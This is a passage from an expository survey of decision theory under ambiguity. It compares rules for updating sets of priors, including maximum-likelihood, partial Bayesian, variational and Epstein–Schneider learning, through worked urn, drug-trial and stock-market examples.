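Maximum-likelihood updating also discards priors that predicted almost as well as the best one. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, imagines an investor who consults three forecasters and then learns that the economy is not growing. The forecasters had given this a probability of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Maximum likelihood leaves only the third forecast, although the second was nearly as good. Kovach's partial Bayesian updating keeps every prior that passes a likelihood-ratio test:

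C_E = {P(· given E) : P in C and P(E) ≥ ρ(E) × max over Q in C of Q(E)}

The threshold ρ(E) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent updates prior by prior, and at 1 it uses maximum likelihood. With a threshold of 0.75, the investor drops the first forecast and keeps the other two. This changes none of the investor's values, because once growth is ruled out, the first two forecasts both give "no change" a probability of 4/5, so its probability still ranges from 4/11 to 4/5. Dropping a prior affects an act's value only if, after updating, every remaining prior gives that act a higher expected value than the dropped prior does.

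In the urn, the best-fitting prior gave "not yellow" a probability of 1, so the threshold applies directly to the event's probability, and the agent keeps the priors with p ≥ ρ − 1/3. For thresholds of at least 1/3, the value of the bet on red is

10 × (ρ − 1/3) / ρ

| Threshold ρ | Priors kept | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | all | 0 | 10/3 |
| 0.4 | p from 1/15 | 1.67 | 10/3 |
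| 0.5 | p from 1/6 | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| 0.6 | p from 4/15 | 4.44 | 10/3 |
| 0.75 | p from 5/12 | 50/9 (5.56) | 10/3 |
| 1 | p = 2/3 only | 20/3 (6.67) | 10/3 |

After the report, the agent still prefers black to red if the threshold is below 1/2, but prefers red if it is above. Nothing in the urn or the report fixes the threshold, so two agents with the same priors can hear the same report, calculate correctly, and bet on different colours because their thresholds are 0.45 and 0.55. Kovach lets the threshold vary with the event, so that an agent who thinks a source is unreliable can discard fewer priors. Epstein and Schneider use a constant threshold, which they call a reevaluation parameter. An observer can recover the threshold from the agent's choices only when it is high enough to exclude some priors. In the urn, every threshold up to 1/3 produces the same behaviour.

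Kovach derives the rule from the usual maxmin conditions, consequentialism and two new axioms. The first, Weak Planning Consistency, keeps half of Pires's ninth axiom. If the agent likes the plan "f if E occurs, y otherwise" at least as much as a sure y, it must like f at least as much as y after learning E. An act's value after the news can therefore be higher than its prior-by-prior value but not lower. The second, Monotone Reduction Consistency, requires an agent who keeps a prior to keep every prior in its set that gave the event a higher probability. To state this in terms of choices, Kovach uses the fact that a prior is in a maxmin agent's set exactly when the agent would swap any act for a sure payoff equal to the act's expected utility under that prior.

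Raising the threshold never lowers an act's value, because the agent then takes the minimum over a smaller set of priors, but it can change the ranking of acts irregularly. In one of Kovach's examples, the agent is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on blue at both extremes of the threshold, since each bet is worth 2.5 after prior-by-prior updating and 5 after maximum-likelihood updating. With a threshold of 1/2, the agent prefers the bet on red, which is worth 3, to the bet on blue, which is worth 2.5.

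The order of the news can also affect the agent's final beliefs. Kovach gives a set of priors for four states, (1/4, 1/4 − β, 1/4 + 2β, 1/4 − β), with β between 0 and 1/8. An agent that uses maximum likelihood and learns all at once that the third and fourth states are false gives the first state a probability of 1/2. If it learns first that the fourth is false and later that the third is, it gives the first state a probability of 2/3. The first report is most likely under the largest β, so the agent discards the smaller values, which the later report would have favoured. An agent that discards priors early can therefore fail to respond to later evidence that would have supported them.

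Cheng's own rule, relative maximum-likelihood updating, shrinks the whole set towards its best-fitting part:

C_w(E) = {wP + (1 − w)Q : P in C*(E), Q in C}

In the urn example, Cheng's rule is equivalent to threshold updating, and the preference flips when the weight w exceeds 1/4. With other sets of priors, the two rules differ. Kovach shows a case in which Cheng's rule drops a prior that gave the event a probability of 0.8 and keeps one that gave it 0.65. This is hard to justify if the purpose is to drop priors that fit the evidence badly.

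### Values that no threshold moves

The last column of the urn table does not change, because the worst prior for the bet on black is also the prior that fits the report best. The agent therefore still takes a sure 4 over this bet at every threshold. The threshold makes no difference even in the urn with at least 20 red and 20 yellow balls, where the report raised the value of black to 4.

Inertia can also survive this approach when the agent bets on a coin. If the set of priors contains every fixed bias from 0 to 1, maximum likelihood ends the inertia but overcorrects, because after a single head the agent is certain that the next toss will be heads. But if the set contains every distribution over sequences of tosses, some priors assign probability 1 to the observed tosses followed by tails. No test of fit excludes these priors, so the agent still values a bet on heads at 0 however many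 heads it has seen.

Li (2022), in *Updating uncertainty-averse preferences*, suggests that the fault may lie in the maxmin formula and not in prior-by-prior updating. Li considers variational preferences, a wider family in which each prior has a penalty and the agent values an act at the lowest sum of expected utility and penalty across the priors. An implausible prior has a high penalty, so it determines an act's value only if the act's expected utility under that prior is very low. Li shows that, under the natural extension of Pires's axiom, the agent divides each prior's penalty by the probability that the prior gave the event, which raises the penalty on a prior that predicted badly. Maxmin is the special case in which every penalty is zero or infinite, so the division changes nothing.

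In the urn example, suppose the cost of a prior is 30(p − 1/3)². Before the report, the bet on black is worth 3.33 and the bet on red 2.5. After the report "not yellow", they are worth about 4.72 and 4.64. Both values move most of the way to the Bayesian's 5, although the agent has not discarded any prior. The numbers depend on the cost function, which the agent must choose, but the report now changes the value of the bet on black.

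### Confidence and stakes

Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, describes a venture capitalist who knows nothing about a new drug, so its cure rate could be anything from 0 to 1. In a trial, 75 of 100 patients recover. After prior-by-prior updating, the probability that the next patient recovers still ranges from 0 to 1. After maximum-likelihood updating, it is exactly 0.75, as it would be if the trial had only four patients and three recovered. Hill thinks a sensible investor would not update in either way.

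Hill's agent has a nested family of sets of priors. A small set represents precise beliefs that the agent holds with little confidence, and a large set represents the vaguer beliefs in which it has more. The more important a decision is, the larger the set to which the agent applies the maxmin formula. After learning E, the agent replaces each set C in the family with

{P(· given E) : P in C and P(E) ≥ ρ_E(C)}

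where the threshold ρ_E is lower for larger sets. If no prior in a set passes, the agent gives up the beliefs specific to that set and relies on those it holds with more confidence. The main axiom says that if the news leaves all the relevant conditional preferences intact at one level of stakes, it also leaves them intact at every higher level.

For the drug, the threshold is easiest to state relative to the best-fitting cure rate, 0.75, which is also Hill's approach. Suppose that for a small bet the investor discards any cure rate that makes the trial result less than a tenth as probable as 0.75 does. The remaining rates run from about 0.65 to 0.83, so a bet that pays 10 if the next patient recovers is worth about 6.5. For a larger investment the investor might use a threshold of one in a thousand. The range is then 0.57 to 0.88, and the investment is worth about 5.7 for every 10 it would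 pay. If the decision requires the highest possible confidence, the threshold is zero, so the investor discards no cure rates and learns nothing useful from the trial.

On this account, the same person can seem unable to learn when the stakes are high and quick to learn when they are low. Someone trying to explain why a preference hasn't changed could therefore offer the agent a smaller version of the bet. Hill knew of no experiment that had tested this link between updating and stakes. The agent also has more to choose, because the account requires a threshold for each set and a rule that matches sets to stakes.

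*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) proposes an updating rule that lets an agent learn from complete ignorance without a threshold. The paper derives the rule from general requirements on how an agent should process information. It describes beliefs by possibilities from 0 to 1, with at least one hypothesis at 1. To update, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's possibility by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then divides by the largest such product. A completely ignorant investor gives every cure rate a possibility of 1. After the trial, 0.75 still has a possibility of 1, but 0.65 has only about 0.1. Turning the possibilities into a range for a maxmin decision still requires a cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.1 again gives 0.65 to 0.83.

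### How ignorance can turn into boldness

Maximum likelihood updating is usually criticised for overreacting, because the agent relies entirely on one extreme prior. Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity Aversion under Maximum Likelihood Updating*, shows that this overreaction can reverse the effect of ambiguity aversion. Two urns each contain a black ball, a white ball and a third ball that is black or white. For the risky urn, a fair coin decided the third ball's colour. For the ambiguous urn, the agent doesn't know how the colour was chosen, and its set of priors contains every probability from 0 to 1 that the third ball is black. A bet that pays 10 on a black draw is worth 5 with the risky urn and 10/3 with the ambiguous one.

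Someone then draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back. For the risky urn, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the third ball is black to 2/3, and the bet is worth 5.56. For the ambiguous urn, Heyen uses a threshold of 4/5, so the agent keeps only the priors under which the draw was at least 4/5 as likely as under the best-fitting prior. The best-fitting prior is certainty that the third ball is black, which gives the draw a probability of 2/3, so the cutoff is 8/15. After updating, the remaining priors put the probability that the third ball is black at 3/4 or more, and the bet is worth at least 5.83. The agent now prefers the ambiguous urn, even though the evidence from both urns was the same.

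Heyen also compares this agent with a second maxmin agent whose set is narrower, with probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4 that the third ball is black. The second agent values the ambiguous bet more highly than the first agent does before the draw, at 4.17, but less highly afterward, at 5.24. Its set never included certainty that the third ball was black, so its standard of fit is lower and it keeps priors that the first agent discards.

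In this example, any threshold below 3/4 avoids the reversal. Heyen proves that no positive threshold avoids the underlying problem in every urn: a long enough run of black draws can make the agent with the wide set reject every belief that an agent with a narrower set still holds. The agent that was initially more cautious then values some bet on the urn's contents more than the other agent does, though not necessarily one on the next draw. For example, suppose an urn has one black ball, one white ball and 19 unknown ones, and the threshold is 0.1. After 14 black draws, the agent with the wide set has discarded the Bayesian's even spread over the possible contents, but it still values a bet of 10 on black at only about 8.1, against the Bayesian's 9.1. Heyen's result is therefore a strong objection to high thresholds but a weaker one to low ones. Heyen prefers prior-by-prior updating with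 the dogmatic priors left out from the start.

### One best guess among many priors

The agent in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025) has a set of plausible priors but values acts by a single best guess, the benchmark prior, so it is not averse to ambiguity. After news, it keeps the plausible priors that fit the news best and updates them by Bayes' rule. Its new benchmark is the updated prior closest to the update of its old benchmark. Distance here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

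If the benchmark for the three-colour urn is equal thirds, the agent values the bets on black and red at 10/3 each. After "not yellow", only the prior without yellow balls remains, so red rises to 20/3 and black stays at 10/3. A Bayesian with the same initial guess would value both at 5. The value of black can therefore stay the same without any worst-case reasoning. In a 2021 version of the paper, Suleymanov adopts an axiom that requires this. The agent knows the combined share of red and yellow and only guesses how it divides, so learning that the ball is not yellow must not change its willingness to bet on "red or yellow".

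A Bayesian could also arrive at these numbers by considering how the report came about. Suppose the person who saw the ball had decided in advance to say either "not red" or "not yellow", whichever was true, and to toss a fair coin if the ball was black. If red, black and yellow each start at 1/3, the probability that the ball is black and the report is "not yellow" is 1/6, and the probability that the ball is red and the report is "not yellow" is 1/3. After that report, black therefore stays at 1/3 and red rises to 2/3. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) proves that, for an agent with a single belief, any updating rule that meets a weak condition on responding to information agrees with Bayes' rule under some account of how the messages arise. Calling an unchanged value a mistake therefore requires knowing what the agent believed about the reporter.

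Choosing the best-fitting prior can also make a preference stickier. Suleymanov explains confirmation bias in this way. In a numerical version of this explanation, an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and then sees a signal against it. The signal has a probability of 0.7 if the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, the agent's best guess is that the signal has a probability of 0.3, but it could be as high as 0.5. With the best guess, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the hypothesis to 0.39, and the agent should bet against it. But the agent adopts 0.5 instead, because that figure makes the observed signal most likely. The probability of the hypothesis is then 0.52, and the agent keeps betting on it. A maxmin agent who used maximum likelihood would do the same. One who updated prior by prior would value a bet that pays 10 if the hypothesis is true at 3.9 and the opposite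 bet at 4.8, and would switch to betting against the hypothesis.

### When every prior fits equally well

None of these selection rules helps in the case of the boxer, the wrestler and the coin. Every prior gave the report "match" a probability of 1/2, so the agent has no grounds for discarding any of them, and the value of the bet on heads still falls from 5 to 0.

Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, offers a rule for such cases. In Tang's example, someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue. The agent receives a message about the coin that is true if the ball is red and false if it is blue. Under the conditional maximum-likelihood rule, or CML, the agent finds for each state the highest probability that any prior gives to that state together with the signal, and then rescales:

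P(s given signal) = max over P of P(s and signal) / sum over all states t of [max over P of P(t and signal)]

If the message is "tails", the highest joint probability for tails is 1/2, from an urn with only red balls. For heads it is also 1/2, from an urn with only blue balls. The probability of tails is therefore still 1/2, and a bet of 10 on tails keeps its value of 5. The unchanged value is intended, since Tang designed the rule partly to fit an experiment in which ambiguity-averse people did not usually lower their values after such messages.

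Because CML always produces a single probability for each state, it never causes dilation, and the order in which independent signals arrive does not matter. But it combines figures from priors that cannot all be true, since the urn cannot be both all red and all blue. In a three-state example of Tang's, both priors give the first state a probability of 4/9 after the signal, as does every mixture of them, yet the agent assigns it 1/3. Tang also proves that someone who can choose the signals, and make them ambiguous, can manipulate such an agent to get almost the best possible outcome for themselves. The rule also requires a single prior over the states that determine payoffs, so it does not cover the three-colour urn, where the share of red balls is itself ambiguous.

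In other cases, no amount of data separates the priors. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies agents whose data depend on only some features of what they want to know. Updating changes their beliefs about those features, but not their beliefs about everything else given those features. Suppose an observer who cannot tell red from yellow watches repeated draws from the three-colour urn and reports only whether each ball is black. Every split of the 80 balls between red and yellow gives each report the same probability, so the agent keeps all its priors at any threshold, and the bet on red is still worth 0 after a million reports.

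## Deciding what can be learned: Epstein and Schneider's model

In the last example, a million reports could not change the value of the bet on red because the observer never distinguished red from yellow. Data can also fail to change a bet's value for an agent who sees every draw in full, if it thinks the next draw may not be produced the same way as the past ones. Epstein and Schneider built their 2007 model for such an agent. Before any data arrive, the agent divides its environment into features that stay constant, which it tries to learn, and features that vary in ways it doesn't understand, which it does not try to learn. This division determines which bets' values the data can change, and by how much.

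### Three ways to fill an urn

The model's motivating examples use urns that hold five balls, each black or white. One is a coin ball. A fair coin, tossed out of the agent's sight, determined its color, black for heads or white for tails. The urns differ in their other four balls.

In the known-odds urn, two of the four balls other than the coin ball are black and two are white. In the fixed urn, the agent knows only that these four include at least one ball of each colour. Every period, someone draws a ball from each urn, shows it to the agent and puts it back. The third case is a sequence of changing urns. The coin ball keeps its colour, but every period a new administrator replaces the other four balls. No administrator knows what the earlier ones did or which balls were drawn, and the only rule is that the four include at least one of each colour.

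The agent bets on the colour of the next ball. Before any draws, the fixed urn and the changing urns look the same, and an ambiguity-averse agent should prefer the known-odds urn to both. Epstein and Schneider think this preference should survive a short run of draws. The agent should eventually stop preferring the known-odds urn to the fixed urn, because enough draws reveal the fixed urn's composition. But the agent should always prefer the known-odds urn to the changing urns, because past draws don't show how the next administrator will fill the urn. Epstein and Schneider also expect the agent, after seeing a black ball from each, to prefer betting on black with the fixed urn, because the black ball is still in that urn, while an administrator may have removed the one drawn from the changing urn.

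A Bayesian who treats all the draws as coming from one unchanging process cannot make these choices, because such an agent never prefers odds just because they are known. However, the choices come from Epstein and Schneider's intuitions about sensible behaviour, not from an experiment.

### Parameters, likelihoods and theories

The model has four ingredients. The parameter θ stands for the constant features. The set of priors M₀ represents the agent's initial beliefs about θ. Each likelihood in the set L gives the probability of every outcome for every value of θ, and the agent thinks any likelihood in L might govern any period. The reevaluation parameter α is greater than 0 and at most 1.

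At time t the agent has a set M_t of updated beliefs about θ. Its beliefs about the next outcome combine every member of that set with every likelihood:

P_t = {sum over θ of μ(θ) × ℓ(· given θ) : μ in M_t, ℓ in L}

The agent values a bet on the next outcome by its lowest expected utility over the probabilities in P_t. Building up beliefs one period at a time also keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

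To get M_t, the agent looks back and asks how the data might have arisen. A theory consists of one prior from M₀ and one likelihood for each past period, and the likelihoods may differ from period to period. The theory gives the observed data s₁, …, s_t the probability

D = sum over θ of μ₀(θ) × ℓ₁(s₁ given θ) × … × ℓ_t(s_t given θ)

The agent keeps a theory if its D is at least α times the highest D of any theory. It then applies Bayes' rule to each theory it keeps, and the resulting posteriors form M_t.

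The agent discards theories that fit past data badly, but it still uses every likelihood in L to predict the next period, because it has decided that it cannot learn which likelihood comes next. It repeats the test on the full history every period, so a theory discarded early can return when later data favour it. If M₀ and L have one member each, the model reduces to the Bayesian one.

For the first two urns, θ is the share of black balls, and there is only one likelihood, since the chance of drawing black is simply θ. The known-odds urn needs one prior, split evenly between 2/5 and 3/5. The fixed urn needs many priors. For the changing urns, θ is the colour of the coin ball, with a single prior of 1/2 on each colour, and the ambiguity is all in the likelihoods. If m is the expected number of black balls among the other four, which can be anything from 1 to 3, then

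ℓ(black given a black coin ball) = (m + 1)/5

ℓ(black given a white coin ball) = m/5

### What one black draw is worth

Write μ for the lowest probability the agent gives to a black coin ball. In the worst case the next administrator puts in only one other black ball, so with the changing urns

lowest chance of black next = (1 + μ)/5

Before any draw, μ is 1/2 and the lowest chance of black is 0.300. If the first ball is black, Bayes' rule raises μ to (m + 1)/(2m + 1), where m is the number of other black balls in the first urn. That is 2/3 if there was one other black ball and 4/7 if there were three. A black draw is weaker evidence about the coin ball when more of the other balls are black. The lowest chance that the next ball is black is therefore (1 + 4/7)/5, or about 0.314.

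This calculation assumes that the first urn had three other black balls and that the second has one. With the fixed urn, the agent can't assume both. If the urn has one other black ball now, it also had one at the first draw, so the coin ball is black with probability 2/3 and the next ball is black with probability (1 + 2/3)/5, or 0.333. The agent therefore prefers the fixed urn, as Epstein and Schneider wanted. The figure of 0.333 holds only if α is at most 3/7, because the draw had a probability of 0.3 under this theory and 0.7 under the best one. (The paper's appendix gives the limit as 3/4, which appears to be a slip.) A higher α raises the value of the fixed urn and leaves the other figure at 0.314, so the agent still prefers the fixed urn.

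The table gives the value of a bet that pays 10 if the next ball is black.

| What the agent has seen | Known-odds urn | Fixed urn | Changing urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| One black draw | 5.2 | 3.33 | 3.14 |
| Very many draws, 60 per cent black | 6 | 6 | 4 |

A bet on black can never be worth more than the 4 in the last row. Even an agent who knows that the coin ball is black must allow for a next urn with only one other black ball, which gives a chance of 2/5. The same limit applies to bets on white. A bet of 10 on the toss of a fair coin is worth 5, so the agent prefers it to a bet on either colour, however many draws there have been. If 70 per cent of a million draws were black, a Bayesian who thinks that they all came from one process would put the chance of black next at about 0.7 and switch from the coin to the urn. The ambiguity-averse agent's preference is sticky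 by comparison, because the agent stays with the coin even though the value of the bet on black has risen by a third.

How long the preference lasts depends on the width of L, which Epstein and Schneider treat as subjective. An agent who finds an even split of the other balls more plausible than a lopsided one might let m run only from 2 − ε to 2 + ε. If the coin ball proves to be black, the bet on black is eventually worth 2 × (3 − ε), which is more than 5 whenever ε is below 1/2. In that case the agent starts out preferring the fair coin and ends up preferring the urn. Replacing the balls therefore makes the preference for the fair coin permanent only if the agent also takes quite lopsided urns seriously every time. But with any positive ε, the agent will always prefer the known-odds urn with a coin ball of the same colour to the changing urns.

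### Samples that make the agent less sure

Over short samples, the agent's beliefs about the coin ball can become less precise as data come in. Epstein and Schneider report that with α = 0.1, three black draws in five take the probability of a black coin ball from exactly 1/2 to a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. At the upper end, the agent supposes that the black balls came from urns with only one other black ball, so the coin ball is probably black. At the lower end, it supposes that every urn had three other black balls. The black draws are then weak evidence about the coin ball, and the two white draws suggest that it is white.

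With α = 0.001, the range widens further between the fifth draw and the twentieth, because the agent tolerates theories that fit the data less well and a longer sample allows more extreme ones. Six black draws from urns that each had one other black ball would be much stronger evidence for a black coin ball than three such draws. The figures below follow from the model's formulas.

| Draws seen, with α = 0.001 | Probability that the coin ball is black | Lowest chance of black next |
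|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.300 |
| 1 black | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.314 |
| 3 black in 5 | 0.37 to 0.82 | 0.274 |
| 6 black in 10 | 0.26 to 0.95 | 0.252 |
| 60 per cent black in the long run | close to 1 | close to 0.4 |

Most of the first ten draws were black, yet the bet on black has fallen in value from 3 to 2.52. The bet on white has lost value too, because the agent has become less sure what can be inferred from the draws about the coin ball. A Bayesian who assumed the other four balls were evenly split would have raised the probability of a black coin ball to 0.6 after five draws and about 0.69 after ten.

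The widening does not last. Past draws are also evidence about past administrators. A theory in which every black ball came from an urn with few black balls fits worse as the sample grows, and eventually fails the test. In one of Epstein and Schneider's simulated samples, the range narrows during a long phase of mostly black draws, then widens again after a single white ball.

### What the agent learns in the long run

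Epstein and Schneider prove that the agent becomes certain of θ under certain conditions. θ must have finitely many possible values, and the frequencies of the outcomes must converge. One value must explain those frequencies better than any other when each is paired with its best-fitting likelihoods. At least one prior must give that value positive probability, and the positive probabilities that priors give it must not be arbitrarily small. Beliefs about the next outcome then approach the set of likelihoods for the true θ and stay there.

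With the changing urns, if the coin ball is black, each draw has a probability of at most 4/5 of being black and at most 3/5 of being white. If the coin ball is white, these limits are reversed. The agent therefore eventually becomes certain that the coin ball is black if more than half of the draws are black, or white if fewer than half are. The theorem does not apply if the frequency is exactly one half. If 60 of 100 draws are black, the sample is at most about 1/315 as probable under any theory on which the coin ball is almost certainly white as it is under the leading theory, so an agent with α = 0.01 discards any such theory.

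Any positive α gives the same limit and affects only the speed of learning. An α of zero, which the model excludes, would change the result. If 60 per cent of draws were black, the agent could always explain them by a white coin ball and three other black balls in every urn, and its range for the coin ball would spread towards 0 to 1. In the fixed urn, the agent would never discard a prior that was certain of one other black ball, whatever the evidence against it, and would value the bet on black at 4 instead of 6. That would be belief inertia, which differs from the persistence that Epstein and Schneider intend, because their agent discards bad theories of the past and remains ambiguity-averse only about what it never expected to learn.

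The same data can therefore leave one preference unchanged and reverse another. Suppose the agent may also bet on the colour of the coin ball. After enough black draws, a bet of 10 on a black coin ball is worth nearly 10, so the agent prefers it to the fair coin, but it still prefers the fair coin to a bet on the next ball. When someone's preference stays the same after a lot of evidence, it is useful to ask whether that evidence has changed their mind about anything else.

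In a 2004 draft of the paper, Epstein and Schneider considered this bet after a single draw. A black draw from the known-odds urn raises the chance of a black coin ball to exactly 3/5. A black draw from an urn whose other balls are ambiguous raises it to somewhere between 4/7 and 2/3. Both bets were worth 5 before the draw, but the bet on the known-odds urn is now worth 6 and the other 5.71, so the agent now prefers the known-odds urn. By symmetry, white draws have the same effect on bets on a white coin ball. A Bayesian could prefer the known-odds urn in both cases only by believing that the other balls tend to match the coin ball, which contradicts the description of how the urn was filled.

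### Growing confidence and the stock market

News can also change an ambiguity-averse agent's choices without changing a Bayesian's. The 2004 draft describes someone deciding how much earthquake insurance to buy. Geologists' estimates of the chance of a major earthquake in the next five years range from 1 to 4 per cent, and a Bayesian averages them to get, say, 2 per cent. A research breakthrough then leads all the geologists to agree on 2 per cent. The Bayesian buys the same insurance as before. A maxmin agent, who had been insuring as if the chance were 4 per cent, would now pay half as much for the same cover.

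In the 2007 paper, Epstein and Schneider apply this idea to an investor who divides wealth between shares and a riskless asset and learns about the equity premium, the average return on shares above the riskless rate. The mean monthly return is θ + λ_t. The investor tries to learn θ from past returns. The other term varies between −λ̄ and λ̄ for reasons that the investor will never understand. After t months, an investor who looks only one short trading period ahead and has a positive estimate of the premium puts this share of wealth into stocks:

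share in stocks = max{0, (estimated premium − λ̄ − σb/√t) / σ²}

Here σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns and b = √(−2 ln α), so the investor takes more theories seriously when α is lower. A Bayesian with the same logarithmic utility invests a fraction of wealth equal to the estimated premium divided by σ², no matter how few returns the estimate is based on.

If the estimated premium is small, the investor holds no stocks, and moderate news doesn't change that. With λ̄ = 0, α = 0.15 (which corresponds to a statistical test at the 5 per cent level) and the volatility of American shares, an investor with five years of data stays out unless the estimated premium is above about 17 per cent a year. With 35 years of data, the threshold is about 6 per cent. In both cases, if the estimate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the ambiguity-averse investor still holds no stocks, while the Bayesian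 goes from 28 to 139 per cent of wealth in stocks, partly with borrowed money. Above the threshold, the two investors respond equally to a further rise in the estimate. The threshold falls as data accumulate, so the ambiguity-averse investor may enter the market even if the estimate doesn't change.

Using American returns from 1926 onwards, Epstein and Schneider calculate that this investor would have held 5.8 per cent of wealth in stocks in December 1976 and 59.3 per cent in December 2004. The Bayesian's share averages 176 per cent with no upward trend, and is higher in the 1960s than at the peak of the 1990s boom. To match the ambiguity-averse investor on those two dates, a Bayesian would have had to start in 1926 almost certain that the premium was about −6.4 per cent a year, and would then have bet against the market in every year before 1963. If λ̄ is 0.001, a range 2.4 percentage points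 wide remains for the annual premium however long the record, and the ambiguity-averse investor holds less in stocks throughout and spends long periods out of the market. These calculations show that changes in confidence can matter for investment, but not that real investors behave this way.

Investors with long horizons are less likely to stay out of stocks completely. An investor who has seen five years of data with an estimated premium of −15 per cent and plans for ten years puts nearly 30 per cent of wealth into stocks. This investor expects to profit later only if the premium turns out to be clearly positive or clearly negative. Good returns would bring the estimate closer to zero and make those later opportunities worse, but the gain from holding stocks would help offset this. The planning horizon can therefore determine whether an investor with given beliefs seems unresponsive.

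### Discarded theories and missing axioms

Heyen's objection to discarding priors, that a single black draw makes a cautious agent prefer the ambiguous urn, first appeared in a 2014 note on Epstein and Schneider's belief dynamics. Lowering α far enough would remove the reversal, but Heyen argues that α is supposed to describe the person, so it should not have to change with the urn. Heyen also shows in the note that the strictest test, α = 1, can be erratic. If the draws from Heyen's three-ball urn are white, black, black and white, the agent is certain after the first draw that the unknown ball is white, has no idea after the second, is certain after the third that it is black, and has no idea after the fourth. In the published version, Heyen adds that the preference reversal occurs even though the agent keeps to its plans and ignores outcomes that can no longer happen.

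The note proposes two remedies. One is to declare some priors essential and compare every other prior with the least successful essential one, instead of the best prior overall. In Heyen's example, if the even split between the two possible urns is essential, the ambiguous bet is worth 4.44 after a black draw instead of 5.83, so the agent still prefers known odds.

Heyen's preferred remedy is to set α to zero and leave extreme priors out of M₀. Suppose the probability that the unknown ball is black starts between 0.05 and 0.95. The ambiguous bet is then worth 3.5 before any draw, 3.65 after one black draw and 6.61 after ten, compared with 6.66 for known odds. Heyen argues that little is lost by leaving out the extreme priors, because in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory the size of the set partly reflects how ambiguity-averse the agent is, and the full set represents the most extreme aversion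 possible.

Heyen worked with a single likelihood and thought both remedies were promising for the full model. The example of the changing urns casts doubt on that. With α at zero, the agent never learns the colour of the coin ball from a sample that is 60 per cent black. Making a theory essential doesn't help either, if it is the natural theory that two of the other four balls were black in every urn. Under that theory, the chance of drawing black is 3/5 each time if the coin ball is black. The chance is the same if the coin ball is white and three of the other balls were black in every urn, so the agent ends up keeping both explanations. Heyen has found a real fault in the likelihood test, but when the likelihoods vary this much, the agent can't learn anything unless something rules out strained accounts of the past.

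Epstein and Schneider also admit that they have no axioms for this particular model of learning, although axioms support their general framework. The Bayesian model has de Finetti's theorem, which shows that an agent who regards the order of the observations as irrelevant must behave as if it were learning a fixed parameter. Their model has no equivalent theorem, so nobody can say exactly which patterns of choice would confirm or refute it. They defend it as a plausible account of how someone might think in a complicated environment, and they point out that applied Bayesian researchers also rely on plausibility when they choose a particular prior and likelihood.

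The more serious gap, for explaining why a preference has not changed, is that the model takes the division between learnable and unlearnable features as given. It shows what follows if an agent believes that the next urn may differ from the last, but doesn't establish whether the agent should believe this. An investor who attributes every surprising return to unexplained temporary factors could fit the model perfectly and still be wrong. Epstein and Schneider reply that the Bayesian also makes such a division without explaining it, and that the Bayesian's division is more extreme because it treats everything except chance variation as learnable. That is a fair comparison between models, but to judge a particular agent, we would still need evidence about whether its environment changes.

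### Does ambiguity fade from a fixed urn?

Epstein and Schneider's prediction for the fixed urn agrees with a 2002 result by Massimo Marinacci. He studied an agent who draws repeatedly, with replacement, from one ambiguous urn, and who has many priors but a single likelihood. If every prior gives the true composition some weight, all of them converge on it and the ambiguity disappears. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, showed that the ambiguity disappears even if none of the compositions the agent considers is correct, as long as the data clearly favour one of them.

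They illustrate this with an agent who believes that an urn is either one-third or two-thirds white. The agent has two priors, which give the two-thirds composition probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4. Suppose the true share of white balls is 3/5, which neither composition allows. The agent becomes certain that the share is 2/3, so the ambiguity fades but the belief is false. The agent's valuation of a bet that pays 10 on white rises from 5 to nearly 6.67, although the bet's true expected value is 6.

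If white and red alternate, the ambiguity persists. After every even number of draws, the two compositions fit the data equally well, so both priors return to their starting values and the bet on white is worth 5 again, even after a million draws. A Bayesian with either prior would also return to the starting point, so ambiguity aversion does not explain the unchanged value. Marinacci and Massari observe that such ties are rare among simple models with randomly chosen parameters, but they hesitate to conclude that ambiguity usually fades. For example, economists have proposed several models of stock returns, and a very long record has not shown which is closest to the truth.

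Ambiguity can also persist because the models differ only about something that never happens. In another of Marinacci and Massari's cases, two models agree on the chance of one colour and disagree about two others, but only the first colour ever comes up. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* gives a more practical example from policy evaluation, where data on average outcomes under a policy do not show what would have happened without it.

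The alternating draws cause trouble because the agent considers only two compositions. Massari and Newton (2020), in *When does ambiguity fade away?*, proved that the problem disappears for many common statistical models if each prior is spread smoothly over every possible value of the parameter and the set of priors is not too large. All the priors then concentrate around the observed frequency, which for the alternating draws is 1/2. The result holds even if the frequency never converges, provided it stays away from 0 and 1. Their example for coin tosses excludes priors that put all their probability on one bias, and is close to the capped sets that allowed learning in Walley's model.

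These results count against ambiguity as an explanation for a preference that survives a long, informative record from a process the agent believes to be fixed. By contrast, Zimper and Ma (2017), in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, wanted to explain experimental reports that people keep violating Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that Ellsberg's choices break, after they have had the chance to learn. In their model, ambiguity can persist even with one fixed urn. The agent discards a prior only if its average divergence from the truth exceeds the smallest possible divergence by more than an amount that depends on what they call a stubbornness parameter.

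Unlike a test with a fixed tolerance, Epstein and Schneider's test keeps a narrower range of priors as data accumulate. Suppose each prior is certain of one bias and a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. With α = 0.1, their test keeps biases from about 0.57 to 0.63 after 1,000 tosses and from 0.597 to 0.603 after 100,000. A fixed tolerance of 0.02 in the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps biases from about 0.50 to 0.69 however many tosses there are. An agent using this tolerance can therefore forever prefer a known chance of 0.55 to a bet on heads. This reproduces the sticky preference, but it is hard to defend as good reasoning, since the agent retains hypotheses that the evidence has all but refuted.

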